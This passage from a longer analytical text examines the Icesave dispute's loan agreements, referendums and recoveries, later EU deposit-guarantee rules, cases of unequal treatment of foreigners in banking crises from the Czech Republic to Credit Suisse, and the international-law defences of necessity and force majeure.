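Other states put pressure on Iceland before its IMF programme began. In November 2008 the Dutch finance minister said the Netherlands would oppose the IMF loan unless Iceland first agreed to a settlement over Icesave. On 16 November Iceland accepted guidelines, negotiated with the EU's help, under which the deposit-guarantee directive applied to it in the same way as to an EU member. The IMF's board approved the loan three days later.

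The programme's first review, which Iceland had to pass to receive the next payment, was then delayed by about six months. When the board completed it on 28 October 2009, the IMF (2009) blamed the change of government in Iceland, the time needed to agree on policies, and negotiations with creditors that had made it harder to secure other countries' loans. The next day, Mark Flanagan, who led the IMF's mission to Iceland, said the Fund had never made an Icesave settlement a formal condition (IMF, *Transcript of a Conference Call on the Completion of the First Review*, 2009). But he said other creditors had, and the Fund had to wait until they were satisfied.

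The IMF's staff report identified some of those creditors. Lee (2009), a journalist who covers the United Nations, found a statement on page 30 that payment of 2.5 billion dollars in Nordic loans had been "linked to resolution of the Icesave dispute". Whether the condition was formal or indirect mattered to the IMF, but Iceland went without the money in either case.

Icesave explains only part of the delay. Flanagan said that most of the policy work was finished only in early August. The three governments revised their repayment agreement on 19 October, and the board completed the review nine days later. The missing loans were therefore the main obstacle for a little under three months. Completing the review released about 168 million dollars from the IMF and gave Iceland access to 675 million from the Nordic countries and Poland, according to *The IMF Executive Board to Review Iceland's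 Economic Programe* (Prime Minister's Office of Iceland, 2009).

The same thing happened a few months later. In December 2009 IMF staff reached an agreement with Iceland on the second review, but the review could go to the board only once there were assurances of financing, according to the IMF's *Press Release No. 09/457* (2009). After Iceland's president refused to sign the repayment law in January, Norway said it would not pay out its loan before the referendum. The review had been due in January but was still on hold after the March vote, according to Gulf News' *Icesave in limbo over depositor guarantees*. The IMF completed it in April 2010, although Iceland still had no repayment agreement in force.

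Delaying the loans therefore put pressure on the government, which needed foreign currency, and probably helped persuade it to sign. But the delay could not make voters agree, and the lenders also had reasons not to let Iceland's recovery fail.

### The loan agreements and the referendums

Under the agreements of June 2009, Britain would lend Iceland's guarantee fund 2.35 billion pounds, and the Netherlands would lend it 1.33 billion euros. In effect, the fund would use these loans to reimburse the two governments for the guaranteed part of each saver's deposit. It would repay the loans in 32 quarterly instalments between 2016 and 2024, at 5.55% interest. The Icelandic state would guarantee whatever the fund still owed from June 2016.

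Most of the repayments were supposed to come from Landsbanki's estate, the assets left for its creditors. But in 2009 nobody knew how much those assets would sell for, and interest would accumulate in the meantime. The first year's interest on the British loan alone was about 130 million pounds, or more than 400 pounds for each person in Iceland.

Iceland's parliament approved the guarantee in August 2009 with conditions. It capped payments in proportion to economic growth and protected assets the state needed for its basic functions. It also wanted to reopen the terms if a competent court later found that Iceland had not been obliged to pay, as the EFTA Court did in 2013. Britain and the Netherlands accepted some of these conditions in October, including a cap of 6% of cumulative growth in Iceland's economic output, but they insisted on an unconditional guarantee. Parliament approved the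 revised deal on 30 December by 33 votes to 30.

In early January 2010 President Ólafur Ragnar Grímsson refused to sign the law, after about a quarter of the electorate had petitioned him not to. Under Iceland's constitution, his refusal sent the law to a referendum. Negotiations continued, and Britain and the Netherlands offered a floating interest rate of 2.75 percentage points above the rate at which banks lend to each other in London, with no interest for two years. Iceland wanted to pay only what the two governments paid to borrow. The talks failed, and on 6 March 98.1% of valid votes went against the December law. This majority is a poor measure of how many voters opposed any repayment, because they knew that the lenders had already offered better terms than the law contained.

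The three governments reached another agreement in December 2010. According to *Government of Iceland Dec 2010*, published by Canaccord Genuity, one of Iceland's advisers, the fund would pay the claim mainly from the bank's estate. The interest rate was now about 3.2%, interest for most of 2009 was waived, and Iceland could take up to 30 years after 2016 to repay any remaining debt. The government expected the deal to cost the state 47 billion krónur, a small fraction of the original claim. Parliament approved the agreement by 44 votes to 16.

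The president again refused to sign, and in a referendum on 9 April 2011, 59.8% of valid votes were against the deal. By then the liquidators expected to recover about 96% of the value of the priority claims, so voters were mostly deciding who should pay the interest and bear the remaining risk. Britain and the Netherlands stopped negotiating and left the matter to the EFTA Surveillance Authority.

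These votes did not cancel any obligation Iceland already had under international law, because a state cannot use its domestic procedures to excuse a breach. But the loan agreements depended on a valid state guarantee, so without one they never took effect. By making the guarantee a condition, the lenders had given Iceland's parliament, president and voters the power to block the deal.

### Where the money came from

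The two governments still had claims against Landsbanki itself, because they had compensated savers and taken over their claims. In October 2011 Iceland's Supreme Court confirmed that these claims ranked ahead of ordinary debts such as bonds, under the priority the Emergency Act gave to deposits.

Because priority claims ranked first, Landsbanki's estate could cover them in full. In mid-2013 the liquidators valued the estate, including earlier payouts, at 1,531 billion krónur, against 1,325 billion in priority claims and 1,677 billion in ordinary claims. If all these creditors had ranked equally, each would have received roughly half of what it claimed, or somewhat more if the liquidators succeeded in rejecting some of the disputed ordinary claims. The law that had allowed Iceland to leave foreign savers out of its rescue also ensured that they, or the governments that had paid them, would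 eventually recover their money, with Landsbanki's bondholders bearing much of the cost.

According to the Dutch accounts, the state had received 811 million euros from the estate by August 2014. It then sold the rest of its claim for slightly more than the amount outstanding, which the ministry attributed to the strength of the estate. The state had also made exchange-rate gains on the earlier payments, some of which came in pounds and dollars.

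The British compensation scheme and the Dutch central bank sued the Icelandic guarantee fund in Iceland to confirm that it still owed the guaranteed amount, as Central Banking's *Cold comfort for Icesave guarantors* reported. The EFTA Court had ruled on the state's duties, which left room for a claim against the fund. By 2015 the failed bank's estate had covered the principal, leaving interest and costs in dispute. The Dutch claim for statutory interest came to about 167 million euros.

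The parties settled in September 2015, and the fund paid 20 billion krónur. The Dutch share was 48.6 million euros. In the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Minister van Financiën* (2015), the finance minister explained that a judgment would have taken years, that its outcome was uncertain, and that the British and Dutch claims far exceeded the fund's resources.

| Dutch state's account | Million euros |
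|---|---:|
| Paid to savers in 2008 and 2009 | 1,428 |
| Received from the estate by August 2014 | 811 |
| Sale of the remaining claim on the estate | 623 |
| Settlement in 2015, after legal costs | 58 |
| Total recovered | 1,492 |

The last payment included about 12 million euros that the estate had already paid out in krónur but that capital controls had trapped in Iceland. So legal action against the guarantee fund brought in at most 48.6 million euros, or about 3% of the total, and the bank's assets provided the rest. Iceland's courts helped by confirming the creditor ranking, but they were applying insolvency law, not enforcing Iceland's international commitments.

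The British result was similar. In January 2016 Britain received a final 740 million pounds, bringing its total to 4.6 billion, slightly more than taxpayers had spent. HM Treasury's *UK authorities receive final payment from Icesave* (2016) credited the recovery to "patient diplomacy and determination". The 4.6 billion includes receipts from both the estate and litigation, but Britain's share of the 2015 settlement was probably less than 2% of it.

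Diplomacy did help with the timing of payments. Iceland could not take the money from priority creditors, but it could delay payment because its capital controls stopped the estate from freely paying creditors abroad. For the 2015 settlement, the central bank granted three exemptions from the controls and supplied foreign currency worth 29.5 billion krónur, according to its *Exemptions and foreign exchange transactions related to Icesave* (2015). Iceland Monitor's *Iceland completes Icesave payback* (2016) reported that the estate needed another exemption before it could make its last payment to priority creditors.

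Recovering the principal did not fully compensate the two governments. The Dutch surplus of 64 million euros was about 4.5% of the original outlay, and the state had gone without the money for up to seven years.

### Collecting the money in advance

Iceland's guarantee fund had been far too small, with only about 11 billion krónur. Deposits in Icelandic banks rose from 530 billion to 3,100 billion krónur in the four years before the collapse, according to the Special Investigation Commission's *The Depositors' and Investors' Guarantee Fund and Deposit Guarantees in general*, part of Iceland's official inquiry into the crisis.

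The EU's 1994 directive did not specify how much money national deposit guarantee schemes should hold. Its replacement, Directive 2014/49/EU, required banks to build up national funds worth at least 0.8% of covered deposits (those within the guarantee limit) by July 2024. The target can be as low as 0.5% in some countries with concentrated banking sectors. The directive also confirms cover of 100,000 euros per depositor at each bank and shortens the normal payment deadline to seven working days, whereas Iceland could take a year under the old rules.

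Advance funding makes a promise more credible because the money exists before anyone is tempted to spend it elsewhere. A scheme that already holds cash can pay foreign savers without parliament having to approve a loan or a tax increase during a crisis. Advance funding also means that banks contribute while they are still solvent.

But the new target would not have solved Iceland's problem. Icelandic law already required a fund of 1% of guaranteed deposits, which is more than the EU now requires. Suppose banks in Norvia, the fictional country used earlier, hold 50 billion euros in covered deposits, and Norvia's fund has 400 million euros. If a bank with 3 billion in covered deposits fails, the fund can normally raise another 250 million that year through a special levy, which leaves it 2.35 billion short. The fund may recover most of this from the bank's estate, but savers are supposed to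 receive their money within days.

The directive requires schemes to arrange short-term funding for such gaps. They may also borrow from other countries' schemes, which do not have to lend. A companion law, Directive 2014/59/EU, gives covered deposits, and any guarantee scheme that has paid them out, priority over ordinary creditors. EU law now includes the kind of ranking that allowed Britain and the Netherlands to be repaid. This improves the chance of eventual recovery but does not provide cash in the first week.

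The 2014 directive also changed who pays customers of foreign branches. If a Norvian bank with a branch in Sudria fails, the Sudrian scheme pays the branch's customers on behalf of the Norvian one, so savers can deal with an institution in their own country and language. But the Norvian scheme must provide the money first. If it cannot, the directive does not require Sudria to advance the payment. Sudria's government would then have to decide whether to pay the savers itself, as Britain and the Netherlands did in 2008.

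### Does the state have to pay if the fund is empty?

The directive is unclear on this point. Under Article 6, as under the 2009 amendment, member states "shall ensure" the cover. Taken literally, this means a state has failed to produce the required result if it lets a guaranteed saver go unpaid, whatever the reason.

But the preamble says that the directive should not make states liable to depositors if those states have set up and officially recognised schemes that ensure compensation under its conditions. A government could argue that creating a properly funded scheme met this test, though a saver could reply that a scheme with no money does not ensure compensation. A court can use the preamble to interpret the articles, but not to override a duty that they clearly impose.

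Savers have a stronger argument than they did under the 1994 text, because the state now has the duty to ensure cover and the rewritten directive explicitly requires back-up funding. But legislators had seen the Icesave judgment and could have required the state to pay any shortfall, and they did not. The rules make a shortfall less likely but don't settle who would be responsible for it.

A common European fund would make deposit insurance less dependent on individual governments. In November 2015 the European Commission proposed a European Deposit Insurance Scheme for the countries in the EU's banking union, which share a system of bank supervision. The scheme would have started by supporting national funds and gradually taken over their losses. Governments disagreed over whether countries with safer banks would pay for failures elsewhere, and the proposal stalled.

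In June 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a narrower reform, which still needed formal adoption. It was meant to make national guarantee funds easier to use when authorities restructure small and medium-sized banks or transfer their business to a buyer. That could protect depositors without having to reimburse them, but the agreement did not create common insurance. The money would still come first from the failing bank's home country, where a banking crisis can use up the guarantee fund just as the government is losing its ability to borrow.

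## Were foreigners treated worse in other banking crises?

Foreigners were sometimes treated worse in other banking crises, but less consistently than Iceland's case suggests. The Czech Republic gave state aid to three large banks but not to a fourth with a big foreign shareholder, and it had to pay compensation. Ireland at first guaranteed only Irish-owned banks, then extended the guarantee to foreign-owned ones within two weeks. Savers in Cyprus lost money, while customers of the same banks in Greece lost none. Equal treatment held best where an outside authority could block a measure in advance, and where including foreigners cost the state little.

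### The Czech bank that got no aid

In the late 1990s four large banks dominated Czech banking, and all of them had serious bad-loan problems. The government helped the three in which it still held large stakes. The fourth, Investiční a poštovní banka (IPB), was already privately owned. The Japanese group Nomura held about 46% of it through Saluka, a company registered in the Netherlands.

IPB received no comparable help, and it failed in June 2000. The government put it into forced administration, and police with sub-machine guns entered the bank. A rival, ČSOB, then bought its business for one Czech crown. According to Radio Prague's *Tlusty*, the state gave ČSOB money to cover the bad loans it took over from IPB, and Nomura called this discriminatory state aid.

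The Czech Republic had a binding investment treaty with the Netherlands. Article 3 required fair and equitable treatment of Dutch investors and prohibited unreasonable or discriminatory measures against their investments. The treaty also let Saluka bring the claim itself.

In *Saluka v Czech Republic* (2006), the arbitrators considered state conduct discriminatory if it treated similar cases differently without reasonable justification. They found that IPB was in a comparable position to the other three banks and that the government had no adequate reason for leaving it out. They also faulted the government for failing to deal even-handedly with rescue proposals from IPB and its shareholders. But they rejected a claim that forced administration amounted to expropriation, because a state may take over a failing bank as part of ordinary regulation.

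This test does not require proof of hostility to foreigners. The government had favoured banks that it partly owned, as a shareholder understandably might, but the cost still fell on a foreign investor protected by a treaty.

On 7 September 2006, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court rejected the Czech Republic's challenge to the award, according to the Czech Finance Ministry's *Extracts from the Settlement Agreement* (2006). The two sides settled that November, before the arbitrators decided on compensation. Nomura had demanded up to 70 billion crowns. The settlement capped the payment at seven billion, and the final sum was nearly 3.6 billion, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Czech state pays CZK 3.6 bil compensation to Nomura*. Nomura therefore received about 5% of its highest demand, more than six years after the bank failed, and did not get the bank back.

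A Dutch holding company would struggle to bring the same claim now. In May 2020, 23 EU countries agreed to terminate the investment treaties among themselves, after the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in *Achmea* against arbitration under such treaties (Ravic 2025, *The Role of International Investment Law in Protecting Investors*). Ravic also notes that international financial regulation consists largely of non-binding standards, a gap that investment treaties partly fill. Within the EU, investors now have to rely mainly on national courts and EU law.

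### Ireland's guarantee and the European Commission

Ireland's case began with a similar complaint but ended much sooner. On 30 September 2008 the government announced that it would guarantee the deposits and most of the debts of six Irish-owned banks. Foreign-owned banks operating in Ireland had to compete without that guarantee, and a saver worried about a British-owned bank in Dublin could move the money to a guaranteed Irish one.

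The relevant promise was in the European Community Treaty, which restricted state aid that distorted competition. A government could support its banks to remedy a serious disturbance in its economy, but it needed approval from the European Commission, an outside body that decided whether the support went too far. Because the treaty already provided for emergencies, an emergency was no reason to set the rule aside.

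In guidance to governments that October, the Commission warned against schemes that let the beneficiaries attract business solely because of state support. The Irish Times reported that the Commission also offered to clear compliant schemes within 24 hours where possible. This gave governments an incentive to comply, in addition to their obligation, because a government in the middle of a bank run needs legal certainty quickly.

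Ireland submitted a revised scheme on 12 October, after about a week of close contact with the Commission, which approved it the next day. According to the summary of the European Commission's *State aid* (2008), the new version was open to banks systemically important to the Irish economy "regardless of their origin". It also had a time limit, required banks to pay for the guarantee and included safeguards against abuse. The scheme covered six Irish-owned banks and five foreign institutions, according to The Irish Times' *Commission approves Irish bank guarantee scheme*. The Irish Statute Book's *Credit Institutions (Financial Support) Scheme 2008* (2008) also committed the finance minister to apply the terms "in a non-discriminatory fashion".

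The prime minister, Brian Cowen, said the changes had not altered the scheme's basic parameters. He had an interest in saying so, but he was probably right, which helps explain why Ireland conceded so easily. A guarantee costs a government nothing up front, and the participating banks would pay a fee. The five foreign institutions also had a significant presence in Ireland, so including them protected Irish savers and borrowers as well as foreign shareholders.

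Ireland's equal treatment of foreign banks was also limited. A small foreign bank whose failure would not have disturbed the Irish economy had no claim to join the guarantee scheme. And the state-aid rules protected foreign-owned banks as competitors, which is different from protecting savers who live abroad. Iceland's difficulty in the same month was with such savers.

Britain's bank rescue met the same standard without a public dispute. The government notified the European Commission of its package on 11 October 2008, and the Commission approved it quickly, noting that it provided for non-discriminatory access. Equal treatment rarely makes news when a government includes it from the start, so looking only at well-known cases probably understates how often states comply.

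### Fortis, where cooperation lasted five days

Governments can also protect their own citizens by giving up on a joint solution. In a memorandum of understanding that took effect in June 2008, the EU's finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors agreed how to handle the failure of a cross-border bank. They would share information, look for the solution with the lowest overall cost, and divide any public cost fairly. The memorandum was expressly not legally binding.

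The crisis at Fortis tested it less than four months later. The Belgian-Dutch bank and insurer had strained its finances by helping to buy the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and in September 2008 it was losing funding fast. On 28 September Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg announced a joint rescue worth 11.2 billion euros, but each government would put its money into the part of the group in its own country.

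On 3 October the Dutch government instead bought the group's Dutch businesses outright, for 16.8 billion euros. Belgium took over the rest of the bank and arranged to sell most of it to BNP Paribas, a French bank. The three countries ended up with separate national plans for a company that had needed a single one.

Depositors in all three countries kept their money, so the case differs from Icesave. The losses fell on shareholders, whatever their nationality. The break-up was not plainly irrational, because each parliament could see what its taxpayers were buying, and the governments had no agreed formula for sharing losses on cross-border businesses. A promise to share losses "fairly" gives governments little guidance over a weekend when nobody knows how large the losses are.

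The memorandum gave neither government a legal claim against the other, but shareholders had more success in the domestic courts. In December 2008 the Brussels Court of Appeal suspended the sale and required a shareholder vote. The parties then renegotiated the deal, but the Dutch businesses stayed under Dutch ownership. The Chinese insurer Ping An, the group's largest shareholder, brought an investment-treaty claim against Belgium. The arbitrators dismissed it in 2015 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether Belgium had treated the company fairly.

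### Cyprus, where savers at home did worse

Location also mattered in Cyprus, but it had the opposite effect. Cyprus's two largest banks, Bank of Cyprus and Laiki, lost heavily when Greece wrote down its debt to private investors in 2012. Cypriot banks' losses on Greek bonds exceeded four billion euros, about a quarter of the country's annual economic output. Cyprus asked the other euro countries for help, and they agreed to lend on the condition that the two banks be restructured without money from the rescue programme.

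The government first proposed a levy on all bank deposits, which parliament rejected on 19 March 2013. The plan that replaced it protected deposits up to the insured limit of 100,000 euros and imposed losses on amounts above it.

How much a customer with 300,000 euros kept depended on the bank and the location of the branch. At Bank of Cyprus in Nicosia, a customer kept the insured 100,000 euros, but by the end of July 47.5% of the remainder, or 95,000 euros, had been converted into shares in the bank. At Laiki in Nicosia, the insured 100,000 euros moved to Bank of Cyprus and the other 200,000 stayed in the failed bank. Laiki's depositors lost everything above the insured limit, according to the Cyprus Mail. At a Bank of Cyprus branch in Athens, Piraeus Bank, a Greek bank, took over the branch and the customer kept all 300,000 euros.

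Depositors at Laiki's British branch also escaped losses, because their accounts moved in full to a British subsidiary of Bank of Cyprus. The rule did not mention nationality. People with large accounts in Nicosia lost money and those with large accounts in Athens did not, whether they were Greek or Cypriot.

Fifty-one people and companies sued EU institutions for compensation, arguing among other things that sparing the Greek branches indirectly discriminated by nationality. In *K. Chrysostomides & Co. and Others v Council and Others* (2018), the General Court found that the two groups of depositors were comparable. The Council, which represents the EU's governments, had argued that the Greek branches were in a different situation because the crisis could spread to Greece. The court replied that this risk might justify treating comparable people differently, but did not make their situations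 different.

The European Central Bank (ECB) also objected that this was at most "reverse discrimination", since EU law generally lets a state treat its own nationals worse than others in a purely domestic matter. The court held that this freedom did not extend to EU institutions that helped bring about the treatment. The ECB further argued that Cyprus had sold the Greek branches at market value, so the sale had cost other depositors nothing. The court answered that unequal treatment can affect people's legal position even if it does not leave them poorer.

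The case therefore depended on whether the unequal treatment was justified, a question the Icesave judgment never reached. The court's main evidence was an internal ECB report, which the depositors had attached to their own pleadings. According to the report, cutting deposits at the Greek branches could have led savers to pull money out of other banks in Greece. Those banks were already short of funding and might then have needed more emergency lending than the euro area's central banks could realistically provide. The court accepted this as an adequate reason.

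The depositors made the good point that in 2012 the euro governments had encouraged the Greek debt write-down even though it would damage Cypriot banks. A year later, the same governments treated the risk that Cyprus would damage Greece as decisive. The court replied that crisis measures depend on their circumstances and on the experience gained by then, and that the depositors had not shown why the earlier decision should govern the later one. This answer is weak because the court didn't identify what had changed. But the court was probably right that failing to prevent contagion once does not oblige governments to permit it again.

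On appeal in 2020, the Court of Justice reached the same result for a different reason. It held that savers in Cyprus were not in a comparable situation to those at the Greek branches (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the judgments of the General Court*, 2020). This reasoning is more convenient for governments because they don't have to justify treating the two groups differently. It is also in tension with the EFTA Court's finding that Landsbanki's domestic and foreign savers were comparable.

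The judges did not accept every assertion about financial stability. The depositors had also complained that Cyprus's cooperative banks received 1.5 billion euros of the programme's money. The ECB said that imposing losses on those banks would have done more harm to the economy, but it offered no evidence, and the General Court rejected the argument. The depositors' claim still failed because the court found that the cooperative banks, which were not insolvent, were not comparable to the two large banks, which were.

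Another obstacle was establishing who was responsible. Cyprus had issued the decrees, but under conditions that finance ministers had agreed in the Eurogroup, their informal meeting for euro countries. The same ministers sat on the board of the European Stability Mechanism, the fund that made the loan. The General Court attributed the conditions to the ministers in their role at the fund. The Court of Justice then held that the Eurogroup could not make the EU liable, because it was an intergovernmental body without powers of its own. The court said that injured people could sue the Council, the Commission or the ECB over what those institutions did to carry out the ministers' agreements. *Financial Assistance Conditionality and Effective Judicial Protection*, a commentary on the ruling, objects that this theoretical possibility does not always protect people effectively.

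The lawsuit lasted from December 2013 to December 2020 and won the depositors nothing. In a separate case, Cyprus's Supreme Court refused to apply the country's investment treaty with Poland. The treaty would have given Polish depositors more rights than citizens of other EU countries, which the court found contrary to the ban on nationality discrimination, according to Mondaq's *Inapplicability of bilateral treaties between EU member states*.

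### Novo Banco and the five bond series

Portugal's dispute was also about who should bear losses, but the investors who lost money said that the authorities had chosen a criterion that would hit foreigners. When Banco Espírito Santo failed in August 2014, Portugal's central bank moved its healthier business, including its senior bonds, to a new bank called Novo Banco. By late 2015 Novo Banco needed more capital. On 29 December the central bank transferred five series of senior bonds, with a face value of nearly two billion euros, back to the failed bank. Their holders could then expect to recover only a fraction of their money, while the other senior bonds stayed with Novo Banco.

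European principles for winding up banks call for equitable treatment of creditors in the same class, but they allow exceptions. The central bank said that, to protect small savers, it had chosen bonds originally sold to institutional investors in units of at least 100,000 euros. A group of investors including the American asset managers BlackRock and Pimco replied that the selection discriminated against foreigners.

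This is a typical claim of indirect discrimination and is hard to assess from the outcome alone. Foreign funds hold much of the institutional debt in a small country, so almost any measure aimed at institutions would fall mainly on them. A court would need to know who held the five series and who held comparable bonds that the central bank left alone. Protecting households is a good reason to spare bonds that households own, but it would not explain why the central bank chose some institutional bonds over others of the same rank.

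The investors sued in Lisbon in 2016, but the lawsuit did not stop the restructuring. In 2017 the American investment firm Lone Star bought 75% of Novo Banco, while the five series of bonds remained with the failed bank. The investors' complaint raises a serious question about how the central bank chose those bonds, but it does not establish that foreign ownership was the reason.

### Credit Suisse was a different problem

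When Switzerland rescued Credit Suisse in March 2023, it treated Swiss and foreign holders of the same bonds alike. The rescue is often grouped with these cases because many of the investors who lost money were foreign. The controversy concerned Switzerland's decision not to use a plan it had prepared with other countries.

After the 2008 crisis, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, set standards for winding up large banks without a taxpayer bailout. Under those standards, Swiss authorities had worked with their American and British counterparts on a plan to take control of Credit Suisse's parent company and turn some of its bonds into shares. This would recapitalise the bank while its branches and subsidiaries kept operating.

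Instead, Switzerland arranged for the rival bank UBS to take over Credit Suisse, supported by emergency public lending and guarantees. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of AT1 bonds, which are designed to absorb losses when a bank is in serious trouble. Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, but Credit Suisse's shareholders received about three billion francs in UBS shares.

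In *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), the Financial Stability Board concluded that the plan could have been carried out instead of the takeover that the Swiss authorities preferred. It also identified practical problems, including the need for enough public liquidity and the difficulty of converting bonds into shares under American securities law. Its judgement that the framework was sound deserves some caution, since it was assessing its own standards and nobody had carried out the plan. The standards were not a treaty and left the final choice to the national authorities, so Switzerland breached no duty when it departed from years of joint preparation.

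Bondholders challenged the write-off under Swiss law. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court annulled FINMA's order in a lead case, ruling that it had no sufficient legal basis. The court found that the bonds' conditions for a write-off had not occurred, because the bank still met its capital requirements, and that the government's emergency ordinance did not provide a sufficient basis either. It did not yet decide how to reverse the write-off, and FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court. The bondholders made progress because they had property rights that a domestic court could enforce, whereas the international standards gave them no claim.

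### When lenders retreat to their home markets

Individual cases show what governments did to particular banks and investors. Economists have also studied more broadly whether banks cut lending abroad when they or their home countries get into trouble.

Rose and Wieladek (2014), in *Financial Protectionism?*, studied all the British and foreign banks that lent in the United Kingdom between 1997 and early 2010. They compared each bank's lending before and after a government intervened in it, so that permanent differences between banks would not distort the results. After foreign banks were nationalised, they cut the UK share of their lending by about 11 percentage points and raised their UK interest rates by about 0.7 percentage points.

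Nationalised British banks did not significantly change their mix of loans or their interest rates, so public ownership does not always turn a bank towards its home market. The comparison is also limited because governments nationalised few banks, and those banks were in worse condition than most. A nationalised foreign bank might have left Britain because its new owner wanted it to lend at home, or because it was shrinking and closed its foreign business first.

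*The Flight Home Effect* (Giannetti and Laeven, 2012) found a similar shift without nationalisation. It examined syndicated loans, large loans that several banks make together, across many countries. When a bank's home country had a banking crisis, the bank's bias towards domestic borrowers in new lending rose by about 20%. Differences in borrower quality did not explain the increase, so banks were not simply dropping their riskiest customers. The effect was stronger for banks with less stable funding.

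Neither result proves that any state broke a treaty. National treatment requires governments, not private banks, to treat foreign and domestic companies equally. A private bank may stop lending to a Spanish manufacturer because it knows its domestic borrowers better or has lost its source of foreign currency. The manufacturer usually has no right to a new loan, and national treatment does not create one.

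Nationalised banks are a harder case because a state owns them, but under the general rules on state responsibility, ownership alone does not make a bank's decisions the government's. A complaining state would need evidence such as a ministerial instruction to favour domestic borrowers, or a rescue contract that required it. It would then have to identify a promise that the instruction or contract broke. The studies are useful for deciding where to look for this evidence, but they average across many banks and so cannot show what one ministry ordered.

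### What separates the cases in which equality held

The nationality disputes compare as follows.

| Case | Promise | Who was better off | Who objected | What the objection achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic, 2000 | Binding investment treaty | Banks with large state holdings | Foreign shareholder | Compensation after more than six years |
| Ireland, 2008 | Binding state-aid rules | Irish-owned banks, at first | European Commission | Access for foreign-owned banks within two weeks |
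| Fortis, 2008 | Non-binding memorandum | No national group of depositors | Shareholders | A vote and revised terms, but no reunification |
| Cyprus, 2013 | EU principle of equal treatment | Depositors at Greek branches | Large depositors in Cyprus | Nothing |
| Novo Banco, 2015 | Equitable treatment of creditors, with exceptions | Holders of other senior bonds | Mostly foreign funds | No reversal before the bank's sale |

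Ireland and the Czech Republic offer the clearest contrast. Both had made binding promises, and both initially left foreign-owned banks or their shareholders out of a rescue. Ireland corrected the exclusion because it needed approval before its guarantee was legally secure. The Czech government faced no comparable check then, and a competitor had owned IPB's business for years when the arbitrators ruled. The timing of the review probably mattered more than the difference between the two legal tests, which were much alike.

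Equal treatment was also cheap for Ireland, as it would not have been for Iceland with its foreign depositors. Admitting five more institutions to the guarantee required no immediate spending and protected people inside the country. The case does not show that the Commission could have made a nearly bankrupt government pay savers abroad.

Cyprus suggests that foreigners can also do well because they matter to the governments lending the money. The euro governments feared that losses at the Greek branches would spread through Greece and leave them with a larger bill. Depositors in Athens benefited from that fear without invoking any promise. Savers in Nicosia had a legal principle on their side, but their losses posed much less of a threat to the lenders.

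These are a few prominent disputes, mostly within the EU, and the two clearest examples of equal access come from the same regulator in the same week, so we cannot infer from them how often states keep such promises. They suggest that a duty of equal treatment is most useful when someone can enforce it before the money is transferred, especially if the excluded foreigners have no other way to put pressure on the government.

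## When does an emergency legally excuse a broken commitment?

An emergency excuses a broken commitment only under narrow conditions, which depend on the excuse the government uses. Some treaties contain their own exceptions for emergencies. General international law adds defences such as necessity, which rarely succeed. A government can also suspend or leave a treaty, but it remains liable for earlier breaches. After Argentina's economic collapse in 2001–2002, three tribunals applied the same treaty to much the same events and reached three different results. In trade disputes, World Trade Organization (WTO) panels have refused to let governments alone decide whether a security exception applies. But the United States has kept rulings against it from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the appeals.

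| Way out | Who decides | What the state must show | Is compensation due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception in the treaty | The treaty's tribunal, unless the clause leaves the decision to the state | The conditions in the clause | Usually not, because there is no breach |
| General defence, such as necessity | Any tribunal with jurisdiction | Strict conditions in general international law | Possibly, for actual losses |
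| Suspension for changed circumstances | Any tribunal with jurisdiction | A radical change that nobody foresaw | Not for a lawful suspension |
| Withdrawal under an exit clause | The state itself | Proper notice, and sometimes reasons | Only for breaches before the exit |

Many treaties give no tribunal jurisdiction. Other governments then have to judge the excuse for themselves and decide how to respond.

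### What a state must prove to plead necessity

Necessity is a defence for a state that breaks an obligation to protect something more important. The International Law Commission set out the conditions in Article 25 of its 2001 rules on state responsibility. A state must meet all of them:

1. **An essential interest is at stake.** There is no fixed list. States have invoked the defence to protect their existence, the safety of their people and the environment.
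2. **The interest faces a grave and imminent peril.** Fear of a possible danger is not enough. Experts may still disagree about the future, provided the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.
3. **Breaking the obligation is the only way to protect the interest.** The defence fails if the state had another lawful option, even a more expensive or less convenient one. Cooperation with other states counts as an option.
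4. **The breach does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states concerned,** or of the international community as a whole.
5. **The obligation does not exclude the defence.** Some humanitarian treaties exclude it, at least implicitly, because states wrote them for emergencies.
6. **The state did not contribute to the emergency.** Only a substantial contribution counts against it.

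Even a state that meets these conditions cannot use necessity to excuse genocide, torture or a breach of the few other rules that allow no exceptions.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied the conditions in 1997, in a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint project with Czechoslovakia, citing the danger to the environment. The court accepted that customary law recognises necessity, but it rejected Hungary's plea because Hungary had other ways to deal with the problems and had helped bring about the situation. The court also held that the state concerned "is not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions.

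In a financial crisis, the third condition is especially hard to meet because a government nearly always has a choice of policies. The Ottoman Empire blamed its finances for a delay in paying Russian claimants. Arbitrators accepted in 1912 that a state might put off a payment that threatened its existence, but they did not believe that paying six million francs would have threatened the empire's existence.

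Iceland would have had similar trouble pleading necessity if the EFTA Court had found that it owed money to the Icesave savers. The European Commission had suggested making the new banks contribute to the guarantee fund, and such an alternative can defeat the plea. Iceland would also have had to explain why it let its banks grow so large. A government that pleaded necessity to escape limits on AI development would face a similar question if it had encouraged its companies to race.

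Under Article 27, a state whose plea succeeds must still resume performance as the emergency eases, even if only partly at first, and it may have to compensate others for their material losses. The Commission explained that without the possibility of compensation, a state could protect its own interests at an innocent country's expense. Hungary accepted that it would owe compensation even if its plea succeeded. But Article 27 does not specify when compensation is due or how much, and the Commission left that for the states involved to negotiate. So necessity might let a government put its own citizens first for a time, but Article 27 does not settle whether it must compensate foreigners for their losses.

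### Force majeure and changed circumstances

*Force majeure* applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond a state's control makes it materially impossible for the state to keep a promise. The standard example is a storm that drives a military aircraft into another country's airspace. Unlike a state that pleads necessity, a state in this position has not chosen to break its promise.

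*Force majeure* does not excuse a state from a commitment merely because keeping it has become difficult or expensive. France invoked this defence after it removed two agents early from a Pacific island where it had agreed to keep them. The agents had helped sink the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand. In 1990 the arbitrators held that the defence requires absolute and material impossibility, which France could not show.

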